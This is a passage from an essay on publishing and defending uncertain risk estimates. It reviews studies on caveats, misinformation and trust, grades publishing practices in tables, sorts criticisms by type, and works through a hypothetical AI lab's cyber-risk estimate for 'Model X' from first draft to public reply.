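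General reassurance does much worse. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues gave 6,816 people one of six short messages or none, then showed them 20 real misleading tweets about climate change (*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, 2023). One message stressed that climate scientists agree, and another that they are trustworthy. The tweets worsened people's feelings about climate action by about a third of a standard deviation, and the messages gave almost no protection. A publisher who writes "please interpret these figures responsibly" is using this weaker method.

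Most of this evidence comes from online studies. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that people have to choose to take part in such interventions, and that the few field studies don't measure behaviour such as sharing. None of these experiments tested the kind of warning a forecaster would write, such as "this is not a forecast for 2030". In the cases above, warnings separate from the number mostly failed. For example, RCP8.5's creators wrote that they attached no likelihood to it, but people still called it business as usual.

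A trial with press releases suggests that a qualification is more likely to reach news stories if it is part of the main claim than if it is a separate caveat. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, worked with nine British press offices on 312 releases about health research. For a random selection, they suggested matching the main claim to the strength of the evidence, adding an explicit caveat, or both. They then read 2,257 resulting news stories. When a release's main claim fitted the evidence, 67 percent of the news claims did too, compared with 39 percent otherwise. When a release contained a separate caveat, only 20 percent of the stories had one.

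Those percentages compare releases by their final wording, which the press offices partly chose. The strictly random comparison showed little difference, because many of the other releases were already careful. Still, it makes sense that journalists copy the main claim and cut the paragraph below it, so a qualification should go inside the claim.

### Wording and release

The next table grades the evidence for each step in publishing an estimate. "Tested" means an experiment compared the step with an alternative. "Observed" means one of the cases shows what happened with or without it. "Reasonable" means only an argument supports it.

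| Step | Basis | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Put the event and a calendar date beside the number | Observed | "Within the next decade" became "by 2030" |
| Put the condition in the same sentence, and print paired figures together | Observed | A chart of expert estimates left out the column with mitigations, and so did some of the coverage |
| Say how you got the number | Reasonable | A guess and a measurement look alike as percentages |
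| Give a central figure and a range | Tested | Van der Bles and colleagues; Kerr and colleagues |
| Print a figure beside words such as "unlikely" | Tested | More readers understood the IPCC's terms |
| Write one short sentence that stays true when quoted alone | Partly tested | Adams and colleagues |
| Name the likeliest misreading and reject it | Tested on other material | O'Boyle and colleagues |
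| Say whom you speak for | Observed, mixed | One outlet kept Marks's disclaimer and another cut it |
| Declare what you stand to gain | Reasonable | Readers suspect marketing anyway |
| Publish the data and method | Observed | METR's critics could redo its analysis |
| Set dates for revisions | Observed | RCP8.5 went years without one |
| Say what evidence would move the number | Reasonable | Advice, with no experiment behind it |

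It helps to put the condition before the number in the short sentence, because people who shorten a sentence usually cut the end. The publisher can test the sentence by deleting everything after the number, as a hostile editor might, and checking whether the rest would mislead. The publisher should also be content to see the sentence in a headline, since most people will see nothing else.

Publishers should say what a range represents. "1 to 10 percent" could be a confidence interval, the middle half of a group's answers or the spread of one person's estimates on different days, and readers will generally assume the first. Publishers should also include a plain-language summary, because many readers will otherwise ask a chatbot for one, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that language models still chose words poorly when given the exact statistics.

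Declaring interests is awkward for an AI company, because a low estimate reassures customers and a high one can make the product sound powerful. The company can explain this in a sentence and state how many of the estimators work for it or own its shares. Campaign groups should also declare their interests, because a group that raises money to prevent a disaster has an interest in the estimate too.

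*From perception to action in public health emergencies* (2026) advises health officials to name the evidence that would trigger a revision, instead of saying only that guidance may change. Forecasters can do the same, and say roughly how far that evidence would raise or lower their estimate. Readers can then see that a revision follows a plan the publisher had already announced. But a published trigger also shows anyone who wants to move the estimate what evidence to stage or hide. Results from outside testers make better triggers than figures the publisher collects itself.

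Saying what precautions follow from the estimate may also help. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes a Canadian experiment that used a fictional scenario in which experts were uncertain about a microbe in tap water. People trusted the government marginally more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions.

### Answering criticism

Publishers can't answer everyone, and different criticisms deserve different answers.

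| Criticism | How to recognise it | What it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The critic is right about a fact | A logged correction, with its date, its size and its effect on the conclusion |
| Fair disagreement | The critic has the facts right and weighs them differently | A substantive reply, with data |
| Misreading | The critic has the event, date, condition or source wrong | A short public clarification the same day |
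| Bad faith | The critic repeats the misreading after seeing the clarification | One factual statement, and no further argument |

A critic's hostility is a poor guide to their honesty. The IPCC's chair dismissed a correct objection about Himalayan glaciers, which harmed the panel. When in doubt, a publisher should assume an honest misreading, because dismissing an honest critic can damage the publisher's reputation, while answering a dishonest one wastes only an afternoon.

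It's also better to sort criticisms than critics, because one person can make several kinds at once. Although Trump was wrong that the IPCC had admitted an error about RCP8.5, many people had wrongly used the scenario as a forecast. A good reply would have conceded this while correcting the rest, but the IPCC's statement corrected only the attribution.

METR's correction of its fitting procedure is the best example to follow. Small errors, such as the "greater than 10%" that remained in the journal version of the AI Impacts paper, need the same kind of correction.

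Thomas Kwa's note for METR is a good model for clearing up misreadings. Kwa lists them one by one and then asks, "what conclusions do I still stand by?" Without that second part, a list of limitations reads like a withdrawal. But the note came nine months after the paper, when the misreadings were already familiar. A publisher could write most of the list before releasing an estimate.

The advice on bad faith is reasonable but unproven. After the fact-checks of May 2026, Trump's allies showed little sign of changing their claims. One clear statement still gives later writers something to check against, while a long quarrel gives the claim more coverage. Publishers should also correct mistakes that favour them, such as a headline that halves the risk they reported, because correcting only the alarming mistakes makes them look like advocates.

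### One estimate, from first draft to reply

Suppose a laboratory is about to release Model X and wants to publish its estimate of one danger. The first draft reads:

> We believe there is perhaps a 4% risk that Model X contributes to a catastrophic cyber incident in the coming years, but this estimate is highly uncertain.

Almost every word will cause trouble. "We" could mean the company or a few of its staff. "Contribute to" covers a criminal who uses the model to fix a typing error in an email. "Catastrophic" and "the coming years" have no limits. The 4 percent assumes that the model has no safeguards, which the draft forgets to mention. The last sentence is nearly the vague one that cost trust in the experiments. The rewrite reads:

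> We estimate about a 1 percent chance that criminals will use Model X, with its safeguards on, in a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by the end of 2028 (range 0.3 to 3 percent). Without the safeguards, our estimate would be 4 percent (1 to 10), so we will not release it without them. Both estimates are the median answers of 20 security specialists, 12 of whom work for us, and the ranges cover the middle half of their answers. There are no past cases to check the estimates against. We earn money if Model X sells. The answers, with names removed, are on our website. We will publish new estimates every March and September. If outside testers get past the safeguards and we can't fix the problem within a month, we will raise our estimate towards 4 percent.

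The opening sentence can be quoted on its own. A quote that stops after "cyberattack" doesn't overstate the condition, but it leaves out the size and the date.

A news site publishes the headline "AI lab admits 4% risk of billion-dollar cyberattack". The figure is real, but the condition and the deadline have gone. The laboratory should treat this as a misreading and reply within hours:

> The 4 percent is our estimate for releasing Model X without safeguards, which we are not doing. With safeguards, our estimate is about 1 percent by the end of 2028.

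The reply doesn't repeat the headline, complain about journalists or say that the site took anything "out of context". If the site runs the headline again, the laboratory can link to the reply without further comment.

Deleting the 4 percent might have avoided the headline, but it would have hidden from the public how much depends on the safeguards, and the figure would look much worse if it leaked. The laboratory's own sales staff may be a bigger problem. If they advertise Model X as "99 percent safe", the laboratory has to correct them too, because the estimate covers only one of many kinds of disaster.

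Then a columnist asks why anyone is allowed to sell a product with a 1 percent chance of a billion-dollar attack. This is a fair objection, because the expected loss is at least $10 million and most of it would fall on people who never bought the model. A proper reply would estimate how much Model X helps defenders, say how likely the same attack would be with a rival's model, and explain who would pay for the damage. If the laboratory loses this argument, it should delay the release.

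A statistician who downloads the answers finds two of them in the wrong column, and the corrected median is 1.3 percent. The laboratory logs the change, notes that 1.3 is within the published range, and says whether the correction affects the decision to release.

When the laboratory first updates its estimate, the number may fall even if the danger hasn't changed. Suppose the laboratory published at the start of 2027 and the danger in each year stays the same. By the start of 2028, half the period has passed without an attack, so the chance of one by the end of 2028 has fallen from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. A salesperson could truthfully announce that the risk had halved, although Model X is as dangerous as before. Each update should therefore also give the chance over the next two years, which would still be 1 percent.

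If the attack does happen, better wording won't help, and the laboratory will have to defend its decision to release the model.

### Careful texts go unread, and caveats get quoted

One objection to careful writing is that fewer people will read it. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, measured the uncertainty of the language in more than 2 million tweets about research. When the same person wrote a tweet that was one standard deviation more uncertain, it got about 4 percent fewer retweets. People who habitually wrote that way got about 10 percent fewer. In an experiment, 292 participants were also less willing to share a finding when it was worded with uncertainty (*d* = 0.22).

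The effect is small and concerns vague hedging, such as the experiment's statement that a probiotic "might potentially enhance" the absorption of protein. A date, a condition and a range make a claim more specific, and nobody has shown that they put readers off in the same way. Journalists don't seem to mind caveats much either. Adams' team found no evidence that careful claims or caveats reduced press releases' news coverage. An earlier analysis, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), found that 63 percent of releases with a caveat about cause and effect made the news, compared with 47 percent of those without.

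A properly labelled range has to compete with alarming estimates and is unlikely to spread as far as Coxon's resignation post did. Careful wording mainly improves what people find when they look for the source.

The other objection is that opponents can quote an honest caveat against its publisher. This has happened, as Shendruk's selective quotation from the AI Impacts paper showed, and anyone could do the same with Kwa's "no idea". Publishers can limit the damage by stating the size of the possible error in the same sentence as the caveat. "Our figure could be wrong by a factor of three either way" is harder to misuse than "our figure could be badly wrong".

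Caveats can also weaken a publisher's own case. Two experiments in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive texts with balanced ones that gave risks and benefits, admitted uncertainty and corrected likely misunderstandings. For COVID-19 vaccines, readers trusted both texts about equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated. For nuclear power, readers trusted the balanced text more, but readers of the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly.

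In both experiments, the balanced text gained the most trust among people who started out doubtful or neutral. A laboratory trying to convince sceptics that its risk estimate is honest should therefore choose the balanced version. A campaigner who wants a ban, or a company that wants a sale, may lose some support with it and will be tempted to leave out the caveats.
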